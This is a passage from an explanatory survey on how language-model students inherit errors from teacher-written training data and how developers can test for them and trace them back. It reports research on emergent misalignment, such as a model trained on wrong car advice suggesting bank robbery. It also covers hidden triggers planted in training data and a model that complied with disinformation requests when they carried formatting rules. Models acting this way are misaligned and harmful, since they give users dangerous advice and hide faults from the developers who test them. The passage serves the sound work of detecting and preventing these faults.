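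In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect well beyond code. They had GPT-4o write questions in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and then prompted for correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of these fields, but not after training on correct ones. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model's first suggestion was to rob a bank.

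Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The grading may explain some of the difference, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the researchers did not count as misaligned. Still, the result shows that advice does not have to be obviously wrong to be dangerous.

Wang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model and found a direction in its activations that was most active on quotations from villains and other morally dubious characters. This direction became more active after training on wrong answers. Shifting the original GPT-4o's activations along it made the model misbehave, and shifting the misaligned models' activations the other way reduced their misconduct. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns from web text to imitate many kinds of characters, and that training on wrong advice strengthens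 its tendency to imitate those who would give such advice.

### How much wrong data causes misconduct

In all of these experiments, every answer in the harmful dataset was wrong. Developers also need to know what happens when only some answers are wrong. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, with 10% to 90% of the answers wrong. They conclude that even 10% causes a dramatic drop in performance and safety.

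Their results do not support this. They write in the abstract that 10% to 25% wrong data badly degrades performance but not moral behaviour, yet they describe the effect on both as insignificant in the results section and report a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned outputs in the discussion. Their graph of moral behaviour shows noticeable harm only when more than 75% of the advice was wrong, and none at any level for code.

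A tenfold rise would also amount to only ten dangerous answers to the 400 test questions across the four subjects, or 2.5%, because GPT-4o gave one before fine-tuning. The study has no model fine-tuned on entirely correct data. The point marked as 100% correct is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, so a gap between it and the other models could come from the fine-tuning itself.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, provide better evidence. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained three to six copies of GPT-4o on each mixture. On the standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. The researchers also asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt resemble the coding data. With 20% insecure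 code, 22.3% of these answers were misaligned. Some were still misaligned with 5% insecure code, the lowest share the researchers highlight.

A second experiment trained a model on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes contained none. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but sometimes gave them when a question mentioned fishing or the sea. The table compares the two groups' results for GPT-4o. The two groups graded answers differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

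| Study | Wrong part of the data | Ordinary questions | Questions that resemble the wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Up to 75% wrong advice | No noticeable harm | Not reported |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 90% wrong advice | Noticeable harm | Not reported |
| Dubiński and colleagues | 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% misaligned |
| Dubiński and colleagues | 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% misaligned | 25.0% misaligned |
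| Dubiński and colleagues | 20% poisoned fish recipes | 0% misaligned | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |

No single threshold fits these results. On ordinary questions, GPT-4o tolerated a lot of wrong data, as long as some of the data was sound. On questions that resembled the wrong data, no level tested was safe. As with plain errors, the important rate is the one within a recognisable kind of instruction. Only 20% of the answers in the recipe data were harmful, but all of the fish recipes were.

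The threshold also depends on the model. After training on 20% insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the Python-style questions 31.2% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 22.3% of the time. Adding good data later may hide the problem instead of removing it. OpenAI found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring a misaligned model back to 0% misaligned answers on its test questions. But Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 helpful conversations and could still trigger misconduct with prompts that resembled code.

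### Are honest mistakes as harmful?

In these experiments, researchers told a model to write the wrong answers. A teacher trying to be right makes fewer mistakes, and not all of them push the user towards harm. Some evidence suggests that this difference matters. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on text written by people. These models became broadly misaligned only if they were already slightly misaligned before the training or the training left them slightly incoherent.

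The instruction to give wrong answers could itself have left hidden traces in the text. GPT-4o was both teacher and student in the OpenAI experiments, and hidden traits pass most easily between models when the two are the same. Wang and colleagues raise a similar possibility but give a reason to doubt that it fully explains the misalignment. When they used reinforcement learning to reward another model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers, it also became misaligned, even though it had no teacher's text to copy.

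The format of the data may matter as much as the intention behind it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those most closely linked to misaligned behaviour and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on instructions and answers that a model had written from the same content did, even when the student was a different model. This is a concern for teacher-written data, which has the same format.

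A student also sees only the teacher's text, not its intentions, so a subtle error the teacher was told to make can look just like an honest mistake. If all the answers about one medicine recommend a dangerous dose, the student might learn the same lesson whether or not the errors were deliberate. Scattered mistakes are different, because the correct answers around them suggest a helpful but fallible assistant. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) adds that harmful examples vary in how much misalignment they cause, so counting them gives only a rough measure of the danger.

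Deliberately harmful data is therefore best treated as a worst case. An error rate of 10%, spread over many subjects, is unlikely to make a model malicious in ordinary conversation. A concentrated group of dangerous answers is more concerning, even if it is a small part of the data. In the early medical data that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues audited, four of 60 items (about 7%) contained an unsafe recommendation, although nobody had told the teacher to be unsafe. That is slightly more than the lowest share of insecure code that still caused misconduct. Testing whether such mistakes have the same effect would require training one student on a teacher's own uncorrected errors and another on the corrected answers, then questioning both about medicine. None of these studies did this.

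## Testing the student for errors inherited from the teacher

Ranking the errors in the pairs only predicts what the student will learn, so a developer has to check the prediction by questioning the trained student. A wrong answer alone doesn't show where the mistake came from. The base model may have made it already, most models may get that question wrong, or the student may have learned it from the teacher. The tests that take the least work can't separate these explanations, but they show which answers to investigate further.

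### Comparing the student with its base model

The first test gives the student and its base model the same new prompts, with the same format and settings, and marks every answer. Comparing only the average scores can hide questions that the base model got right and the student gets wrong. If the base model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the student answers 65, the student may have gained 20 correct answers and lost 15, and those 15 are the place to look for harm.

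The developer can then ask the teacher those 15 questions several times each. If the teacher makes the same mistakes, the student may have inherited them. If it answers correctly, the mistakes probably have another cause. Zhan and colleagues collected cases where students switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and the teachers usually kept the right answer when given the same text.

Many developers test with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely token, because the results are easy to repeat. This can hide an inherited error. Li and colleagues trained teachers to end lists early, but the teachers did so in only about a fifth of their outputs, so a complete list was still the most likely answer. Greedy tests of their Qwen3 students found almost no faulty lists, even when the students made the error in sampled outputs as often as their teacher. These students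 learned from the teacher's grading of the students' own outputs, but the same reasoning applies to students trained on teacher-written text. The test should therefore sample several answers to each prompt.

A test can also miss errors if it leaves out answers that a program cannot read. Li and colleagues compared ways of choosing among saved versions of a student. In 13 groups that contained both a healthy and a faulty version, choosing by a quality score based only on readable answers led to a faulty version 62% of the time, compared with 30% for a random choice. With so few groups, the difference could be due to chance. Scoring unreadable answers as zero never led to a faulty version being chosen.

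### Scoring against the truth

Many projects hold back some teacher-written pairs and score the student by how closely its answers resemble them. On such a test, a student scores well for repeating the teacher's mistake in the teacher's words and loses marks for correcting it.

In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment that let them measure the distance to the truth directly. They treated one model, Flan-T5-XL, as the source of correct answers and trained a smaller teacher and an even smaller student on some of its answers. They then trained the student to imitate the teacher, using 50 passes over a fixed set of the teacher's news summaries. At first, the student moved closer to both the teacher and Flan-T5-XL. Later, it kept moving closer to the teacher but moved away from Flan-T5-XL.

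The student's match with the teacher kept improving even on new prompts, whereas in ordinary overfitting a model improves only on examples it has trained on. A test with held-back teacher answers would therefore have shown steady progress. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities and made 50 passes through the data, which is more than most developers make. The experiment therefore shows that the two measures can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do in practice.

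The reference answers should come from a source other than the teacher, such as official documents, code tests or relevant experts. For open-ended answers, a developer may have to use a judge model, which should not be related to the teacher. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate students on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against each other.

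The researchers measured how far each judge favoured its own student, relative to the average of its own verdict and another judge's. For example, if each judge gave its own student a win rate of 60%, and the other judge gave that student 40%, the score would be 20%. These are the scores for two kinds of student, averaged over two benchmarks:

| Pair of teachers, also used as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
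|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score combines both judges' preferences, so it can't be used to tell which judge was biased. Every large score, however, involved Gemini. A developer can't assume that a related judge will be fair just because another pair showed no bias.

A judge unrelated to the student can still share its mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used models' answers as the standard for marking other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it had also given, and it underrated more accurate models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. An older, less accurate judge can therefore make a strong student look worse than it is.

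### Counting shared errors

With trusted answers, a developer can count how often the teacher and student are wrong on the same items. In an invented example, the teacher errs on 20% of test items and the student on 30%. If the errors were unrelated, both models would be wrong on 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%, of the items, but the test finds 12%.

The excess over chance depends on the correlation between the two models' errors. If $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the error rates of teacher and student, and $\rho$ is the correlation, the share of items on which both are wrong is

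$$p_T p_S + \rho\sqrt{p_T(1-p_T)\,p_S(1-p_S)}.$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for cases in which two models accept the same false claim. In the invented example, the square root is 0.183, so $\rho = (0.12 - 0.06)/0.183$, or about 0.33. The rate of shared errors cannot exceed the lower of the two models' error rates, which is 20% here. A raw count of shared errors is hard to interpret without this calculation, because it also rises when either model becomes less accurate.

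Even 12% is not yet evidence of inheritance, because every model makes errors on hard items. Kim and colleagues compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another set of questions, 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% by chance. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.9% of their joint errors, although neither company had published a link between the two models.

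The overlap can be even higher in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If nearly every model gives the same "wrong" answer, the reference answer is also worth checking.

A stricter count includes only items on which teacher and student give the same wrong answer. With four options per item, unrelated errors in the invented example would match on 2% of the items, a third of the 6%. CAPA, Goel and colleagues' similarity measure, makes a similar adjustment using the models' probabilities.

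Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without reference answers. They asked two models separately about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if both models accept both, they share an error.

In tests of 15 models, this method detected between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in writing, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It misses an error when either model is consistent about it, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. A student that has thoroughly learned a teacher's false belief may well be consistent, so finding no errors is weak evidence that the student inherited none.

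### Training a control student

To separate inherited errors from hard questions, a developer needs a control student that starts from the same base model and trains with the same settings, but on data without this teacher's errors. The table continues the invented example with 1,000 test questions, 200 of which the teacher gets wrong, and shows two possible results for the control.

| Student | Wrong where the teacher is wrong | Wrong where the teacher is right | Total wrong |
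|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the teacher's pairs | 120 of 200 | 180 of 800 | 300 |
| Control, if the items are just hard | 118 of 200 | 182 of 800 | 300 |
| Control, if the student inherited errors | 70 of 200 | 230 of 800 | 300 |

In the last row, training on the teacher's pairs added 50 errors where the teacher was wrong and removed 50 where the teacher was right. All three students make the same total number of errors, so their overall scores would be the same.

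The best control is a student trained on the same instructions with corrected answers. Correcting a whole dataset takes a lot of work, but a developer who suspects one group of pairs can correct just that group and test both students on questions about the same subject. Answers from another teacher are easier to get, but they differ in length, style and accuracy, and the other teacher may share some of the errors. The test also needs enough questions. A difference between 12 and 7 shared errors in 100 questions could easily be chance, but a difference between 120 and 70 in 1,000 is unlikely to be. Two training runs on the same data can produce different students, so it is better to train several students on each dataset than one.

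### Thirty teacher-student pairs in particle physics

Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, made this comparison for 30 teacher-student pairs, pairing each of six teachers with each of five small students of different designs. The models classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce at the Large Hadron Collider, by whether they came from a top quark. As controls, the researchers also trained each student on the true labels alone. They trained every student three times.

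In one test, each model was set to accept half of the real top-quark jets, and its mistakes were the jets it wrongly accepted out of about 200,000 others. The strongest teacher made about 310 mistakes. One of the controls, a standard Transformer trained without a teacher, made 514. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two models would have shared about one, but they shared 211. The same kind of Transformer, trained with this teacher, made 235 of the teacher's mistakes. Compared with chance, this student would seem to have inherited nearly all of those 235, but it made only 24 more of them than the control did.

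Distillation also removed many errors. The Transformer's mistakes fell from 303 to 100 among the jets that the strongest teacher correctly rejected. The next table shows the average changes, calculated from the published counts, for each teacher's five students, with the weakest teacher first.

| Teacher | Fewer mistakes where the teacher is right | More mistakes where the teacher is wrong |
|---|---|---|
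| ParT | 85 | 43 |
| MIParT | 104 | 30 |
| L-GATr | 139 | 23 |
| L-GATr-slim | 140 | 19 |
| OmniLearned-S | 149 | 21 |
| ParT, pretrained and fine-tuned | 164 | 21 |

Every student made more of its teacher's mistakes than its control did, but in all 30 pairs distillation removed more mistakes than it added. On average, it removed 130 and added 26. The ratio of mistakes removed to mistakes added was about two to one with the weakest teacher and eight to one with the strongest.

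Agarwal and colleagues also looked at jets on which two teachers disagreed. When one teacher wrongly accepted a jet, its students were more likely to accept it than the other teacher's students were. This is good evidence that students copy their teacher's mistakes, since a general effect of distillation would not depend on the teacher.

The balance may be less favourable for language models trained on teacher-written answers. The student models in this physics study learned from both the true labels (weighted 30%) and the teacher's probabilities (70%), so the labels could correct some of the teacher's errors. A student trained only on the teacher's answers has no true labels to correct them. The physics task also has just two possible answers, and the study does not cover invented facts or bad reasoning.

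### Planting errors to test the test

A test that finds no inherited errors may be too weak to detect them. To check, a developer can plant a known error in a copy of the data, train a separate student on that copy and see whether the test detects the error. The planted error should be harmless, easy to recognise and almost absent from the base model's answers. A second student, trained on the same data without the planted error, serves as the control.

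Li and colleagues also tested for a formatting error other than shortened lists. They trained two teachers to repeat the fourth item's identifier in the fifth position, and the teachers did so in 20.1% and 18.8% of their outputs. The students never made this error before training, but after plain fine-tuning on the teachers' text, they made it in 18.5% and 21.3% of their outputs, about as often as their teachers.

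Developers can usefully plant errors in content as well as formatting. A developer worried about wrong formulas could plant a false conversion rule in one kind of instruction, and one worried about facts could change a few dates. Planting the errors before the filters run tests the whole pipeline, because the filters may remove some of them before they reach the student.

The result also depends on the training method. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that broad properties of a teacher could reach students through sampled text. A planted behaviour that appeared only in rare situations mostly did not transfer this way, but more of it transferred when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. A developer who changes the training method should therefore repeat the test.

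*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) describes useful controls for experiments that plant a behaviour in the training data. One group of students learns the behaviour from the teacher's text and probabilities, and a second learns it from the text alone. A third group has no teacher and trains on the original human-written answers, with the behaviour planted directly in the same share of examples. Comparing the groups shows whether the teacher's probabilities add to the effect of its text, and whether having a teacher matters.

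### A study-abroad adviser that gave false advice

*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, which Md Millat Hosen substantially revised in 2026, shows what a small project can do with these tests. Hosen wanted a model to advise students on admissions, visas and scholarships abroad. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 2,676 conversations. Hosen trained the student, Mistral-7B-Instruct, on 2,274 of them in three passes and held back the other 402.

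A program wrote the opening questions by filling templates with random values such as countries and degrees. Some of the questions made no sense, such as one about a master's degree in data science at Harvard Medical School, which has no such programme. Gemini answered them anyway. The conversations passed every structural check, including those for format, empty fields and duplicates, but no check compared the advice with an official source.

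Hosen then gave the base model and the student the same 50 held-back questions, with greedy decoding. The student's answers were more similar to Gemini's than the base model's were. Their BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts, was 0.161, up from 0.098 for the base model. But a judge from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet family, which was not shown which model had written each answer, preferred the base model on 46% of the questions and the student on 18%, with ties on the rest. On a scale from 0 to 3, it rated the base model's accuracy at 2.14 and the student's at 1.74.

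The judge gave the two models different accuracy ratings on 18 questions, and the base model had the higher rating on 16 of them. Hosen checked the most sensitive of these against official sources and found four false claims by the student on questions where the base model was right. The base model declined or hedged on two of the 50 questions and the student on one, so refusals alone do not explain why the base model did better. Hosen then searched the training data for errors on the subjects of the four false claims.

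| Subject | Student's false claim | What the sources show | Related error in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care in Australia | International students can join Medicare, the public system, after six months | They are generally not eligible and must hold private student cover | They may be eligible after 12 months |
| Harvard Medical School | All applicants must submit GRE scores | It requires a different exam, the MCAT | Entry requirements for the data science degree that does not exist |
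| Medicine at Stanford | Steps for applying for a "Bachelor of Medicine" | Stanford offers no such degree | Entry requirements for a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Oxford, whose degree is the BM BCh |
| Scholarships for Brazilians in Bangladesh | Names of specific scholarships | No evidence that they exist | Commonwealth Scholarships are open to Brazil, which is not a member |

The Medicare match is the most convincing, because the student repeated the same false idea with a different waiting period. The other matches are looser. In the Harvard example, the teacher and the student both invented entry requirements, but Hosen doesn't report a training answer containing the claim about the GRE.

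The training data also contains so many errors that a search by subject will often find a loosely related one, whether or not it influenced the student. A judge model from the same family examined 40 random training answers, checking disputed claims against outside sources. It found a clear factual error in 11 of them (28%, 95% Wilson interval 16% to 43%). Including less certain errors raised the count to 16 (40%, interval 26% to 55%).

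Hosen concludes that the data is enough to explain the student's errors, but acknowledges that he has not ruled out other causes. He trained only one student and used one judge model, which marked each answer once. He also chose the cases to check from questions where the judge's ratings differed, mostly in favour of the base model. The count of four errors to none therefore does not measure how often either model is wrong.

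The experiment also has no control student. Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on true facts that are new to it can make it make up other facts, so the student might have made similar errors even if Gemini's advice had been correct. Training a second student on corrected answers would test this.

Hosen proposes a test that needs fewer resources, but he has not run it. It would compare the base model and the student on two groups of questions: those on subjects where the training answers are wrong, and those on subjects where they are right. If the student's error rate rose by 20 percentage points in the first group and not at all in the second, the wrong answers would be the likely cause. A similar rise in both groups would suggest that the fine-tuning itself caused the increase.

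## Finding the training pairs behind a fault

Once tests suggest that the student learned a fault from the teacher, the developer has to find the training pairs that caused it. Searching the data for the false claim, as Hosen did for his study-abroad adviser, takes the least work. Other methods take more work and rank every pair by how poorly a model fits it, or by how much it probably contributed to the fault. Each method produces a list of suspect pairs, and the developer has to retrain the student without them to find out whether they contributed to the fault.

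### Searching for the wording

Text search works even on enormous collections. Liu (2025), in *Going beyond open data*, describes OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that compares a model's answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data in a few seconds. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the data and can't be extended without losing the match. It keeps the stretches with the least common wording, because a match on a stock phrase reveals little, and displays up to ten source documents for each. The accompanying paper, *OLMoTrace* (2025), explains that methods for estimating each document's influence have not reached this scale because they need too much computing power.

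One of Ai2's models gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its main training data stopped in December 2022. The search found the false date in examples from post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. Ai2 then removed statements about cutoff dates from the post-training data of a larger model. Liu does not report whether the larger model gave the correct date, so the examples are a likely but unconfirmed cause of the error. Ai2's researchers told GeekWire that a match does not prove a direct causal link.

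An exact search misses a training answer if the student has changed the claim. For example, the adviser's false claim about Medicare gave a different waiting period from the training answer, so only a search for the subject would find that answer.

Sometimes no single pair contains the fault, because the student has learned to link two things that happen to occur together. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied Tülu 3, an Ai2 model that sometimes wrote code when a user asked an ordinary question in formal language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its fine-tuning data, and 85% of those uses are in one set of programming examples. Even if every answer in that set were correct, the student would still learn to associate formal words with code.

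Murray and colleagues built a tool called TURF to find such links. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of each instruction and each answer in the dataset, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code". Given a faulty answer, the tool picks the description that best captures the fault and finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions among the training answers. It then counts the features that recur in the instructions paired with those answers. For the unrequested code, formal and elaborate vocabulary came up 831 times.

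A very small group of pairs can cause a fault. Tülu 3 sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models. The likely source was 220 pairs that taught Tülu 3 who had made it, about 0.02% of the 940,000 pairs in its training data.

### Ranking pairs by how poorly a model fits them

A search needs a known fault to look for. Without one, a developer can fine-tune a small model on the dataset and look for answers that it finds unlikely. In the Donkii study, Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared four scores of this kind, and the best overall was the average probability of the answer's tokens:

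$$S = -\frac{1}{EL}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_t).$$

Here $E$ is the number of passes through the data, $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_e(y_t)$ is the probability the model gives to token $y_t$ during pass $e$. A higher score means a more suspicious pair. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.05, a pair with the answer "Canberra" scores −0.9 and one with "Sydney" scores −0.05.

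The researchers judged each ranking by its average precision. They went down the list from the most suspicious pair and, at each real error, calculated the share of pairs so far that were errors. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If a list of four pairs has errors in first and third place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 83%. A random order scores about the same as the share of errors in the test set.

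| Errors | Random order | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Planted in P3 | 50.0 | 84.3 |
| Natural, in Super-Natural Instructions | 34.9 | 48.1 |
| Natural, in Alpaca | 45.1 | 55.4 |

The score found planted errors well but was only modestly better than chance at finding natural ones. Even these figures overstate its performance, because each is the best result from four sizes of scoring model. On the planted errors, precision fell from 84.3 with the smallest model to 66.0 with the largest, but on Super-Natural Instructions the smallest model did worse than chance. A developer with a new dataset would not know which size to use, though Weber-Genzel and colleagues recommend their second-smallest, which had the best average.

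Results also varied with the kind of error. For false facts and bad arithmetic in Alpaca, average precision was 55.7, compared with 29.8 by chance, although there were only 14 such pairs. For noise such as "No input required", it was 49.8, against 48.4 by chance. One likely reason is that the score covers only the answer, while the noise is often in the input. In P3, too, the score was much more reliable at detecting damaged answers than damaged instructions.

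The ranking is most likely to miss repeated errors, because the model learns to give them a high probability. In the earlier example, 400 of the 500 temperature conversions use the same wrong formula. A model trained on these pairs gives the wrong formula a probability of about 80% and the right one about 20%. The ranking would then put the 100 correct pairs at the top of the list, and a developer who deleted them would make the data worse. Averaging scores over all training passes helps somewhat, because the model has not yet learned the error in the early passes. Using scores from the last pass alone lowered average precision by 1.2 to 3.9 points.

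Scoring whole tasks can catch some of these errors. When the researchers gave each task in Super-Natural Instructions the median score of its pairs, average precision rose from 48.1 to 69.3. Perplexity worked best for this, rather than average probability. A single correct answer may look unlikely because its wording is unusual, but such effects tend to even out over dozens of pairs. This makes it possible to detect a fault that makes most answers in a task slightly less likely. Scoring whole tasks doesn't help either if the model has learned the fault completely. The researchers also give no chance level for whole tasks, so the real improvement may be smaller than the 21-point rise. Teacher-written datasets such as Alpaca aren't already divided into tasks, so a developer would first have to group similar instructions.

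### Estimating the influence of each pair

A pair that the model fits poorly may be unrelated to the fault. Data attribution methods estimate how the fault would change if a given pair counted slightly more or less in training.

Let $\phi$ measure the fault, for example as the probability that the student gives the false answer about Medicare. The gradient $\nabla\phi$ is the direction in which a small change to the student's parameters raises that probability fastest. Training on a pair $z$ pushes the parameters against the gradient of its loss, $\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$. If this push points in the direction that raises the fault, the pair probably contributed to it. The standard estimate, called an influence function, is

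$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(z).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, which describes how sharply the loss on the whole dataset rises as the parameters move in each direction. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which that loss rises slowly. For example, take a model with only two parameters, where $H$ is the identity matrix. If $\nabla\phi$ is (2, 1) and the pair's gradient is (−3, 1), the influence is −(−6 + 1), or 5, so the pair promotes the fault. A pair with the gradient (1, −2) has an influence of zero.

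For a model with seven billion parameters, $H$ would have about 49 quintillion entries, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out. They also have to compute a very long gradient for every training pair, and the effect of any one pair is faint in it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, avoid this by working with the model's activations instead of its parameters. Their method takes two short lists of numbers from each training pair. One is the activations at the last token of the instruction, which summarise what the model has read. The other is the gradient at the first token of the answer, which shows how the activations would have to change to make that answer more likely. The method joins these into one list, builds the same kind of list for the student's faulty answer, and ranks the training pairs by how closely their lists match that one.

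The test used three models of seven or eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on clean Alpaca data with pairs planted in it. In two datasets, 250 of the 5,000 pairs were planted. One had harmful answers, and the other had answers whose tone changed whenever the instruction began with "TY". In two smaller datasets, 100 of the 1,000 pairs contained a planted false fact. One changed the symbol for silver from Ag to Na, and the other changed Canada to Korea. The table shows what share of the 100 highest-ranked pairs were planted, as a range across the three models.

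| Planted pairs | Chance | Influence function | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 6–23% | 43–56% | 98–100% |
| "TY" trigger | 5% | 3–5% | 5–10% | 100% |
| Silver as Na | 10% | 35–43% | 39–53% | 94–98% |
| Canada as Korea | 10% | 28–39% | 34–45% | 88–92% |

These results are impressive, but the problem is easy because the planted pairs closely resemble one another and differ clearly from the rest of the data. A plain search for "Na" or for instructions that begin with "TY" would probably have done about as well. The measure also tests only whether a method finds the planted pairs, not whether removing the pairs it finds would fix the fault.

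An influence estimate can also track the wrong feature of an answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's violent advice about revenge, which also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The standard estimate pointed to training pairs about legal terms and tax relief. An estimate of influence on an internal direction associated with evil behaviour pointed to pairs about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

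### Screening pairs before training

Kowal and colleagues also tested two faster methods that need only the base model, so a developer can use them before training. Both start from a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents an unwanted trait. The simplest, the vector filter, measures how far each training answer's activations point along $v$. The other, called projection difference, compares the training answer $y$ with the answer $y'$ that the base model would give to the same instruction $x$:

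$$v^{\top}\left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right],$$

where $a$ stands for the activations. A high value means that the pair would pull the model towards the trait. A low value can mean that the model already answers this way, so that the pair has little to teach it.

These screens worked well when the bad pairs were close in subject to the trait, as extreme opinions are to evil behaviour. They were much less reliable when the bad pairs contained mistakes in school mathematics, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely. This is probably because a wrong sum doesn't resemble evil behaviour, even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse. Full influence estimates were more reliable in these cases.

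On OASST1, a real set of human-written conversations, the vector filter did best. Fine-tuning on all of the data raised a model's harmfulness score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and a harmfulness score of 0.8. All these harmfulness scores are low, and some of the difference may come from training on less data.

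*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that methods based on internal activations could also predict how post-training would change the values of OLMo 3, another Ai2 model. The predictions generally correlated positively with the actual changes.

### A fault traced in real post-training data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a fault that nobody planted. After supervised fine-tuning, Ai2's OLMo 2 refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After the next stage of training, it still refused the plain request, but it complied in 95% of tries when the request included a formatting rule such as "no more than 50 words".

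That stage used 378,000 preference examples. Each has one instruction and two answers, and training makes the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Twenty language models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o graded them to choose the accepted one.

The researchers collected 150 prompts that triggered the fault and averaged the difference in activations between the compliant answers and the earlier refusals. They then looked for preference examples whose accepted and rejected answers differed in the same direction. The top-ranked examples were harmful requests, often with detailed style instructions, where the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. The judge had apparently rewarded following the instructions, even when refusing was the right response.

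Removing the top 30,000 examples and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those examples reduced harmful answers by 78% but slightly reduced mathematics performance. Removing every example that involved any of four particular answer writers reduced harmful answers by 84%.

The 84% figure is hard to compare with the others because reaching it probably required removing far more data. If all twenty models wrote equally many answers, about 37% of the examples would involve at least one of the four, whereas 30,000 examples are only 8% of the total. Different ranking methods picked different sets of four models, and the 84% comes from the most effective set. The researchers could remove examples by model only because the dataset recorded which model wrote each answer.

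### Records of origin

A record of origin lists the prompt, model version, template and filter used to produce a pair. These records can show that many of the suspicious pairs share a source. Suppose 80% of the suspicious pairs came from a template that produced only 5% of the dataset. Pairs from that template are then 16 times as common among the suspicious pairs as in the whole dataset, so the developer can start by inspecting that template.

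Records of how training data was made are difficult to reconstruct later. In *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, Chang and Zhu (2026) audited their own pipeline for synthetic Japanese speech in which care workers hand over information about the people they look after. People wrote the scenarios, models used them to write notes and spoken dialogue, and the pipeline then turned the dialogue into audio. All 113 audited clips had their audio, transcript, notes and list of facts, but much of the information about how the pipeline had made them was missing.

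| Missing record | Question that nobody can now answer |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the writing model; the pipeline stored only a name that can point to newer versions over time | Did the errors begin when the provider updated the model? |
| Speech software and code version for each clip | Did one version mispronounce names or drop words? |
| Version of the prompt that checked whether the dialogue kept to the facts | Did a change to the prompt let invented facts through? |
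| Result of the speech-recognition check for a later batch | Had the check already flagged the clips that caused trouble? |

No attribution method can fill gaps in the record of how a training item was produced. Chang and Zhu give the example of two pipelines that store the same training item, student and behaviour. One pipeline generated the item from a certain scenario, while the other generated it from a different scenario and somebody later gave it the first scenario's label. If the record doesn't distinguish "generated from" from "labelled as", any method will give the same answer for both pipelines, which will be wrong for one of them.

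Later stages of the pipeline had better records. Fixed lists showed that two training runs used the same 182 clips and that the test outputs came from exactly the 39 clips held back. The researchers could therefore establish what each student had trained on, but not everything about how the training material was made.

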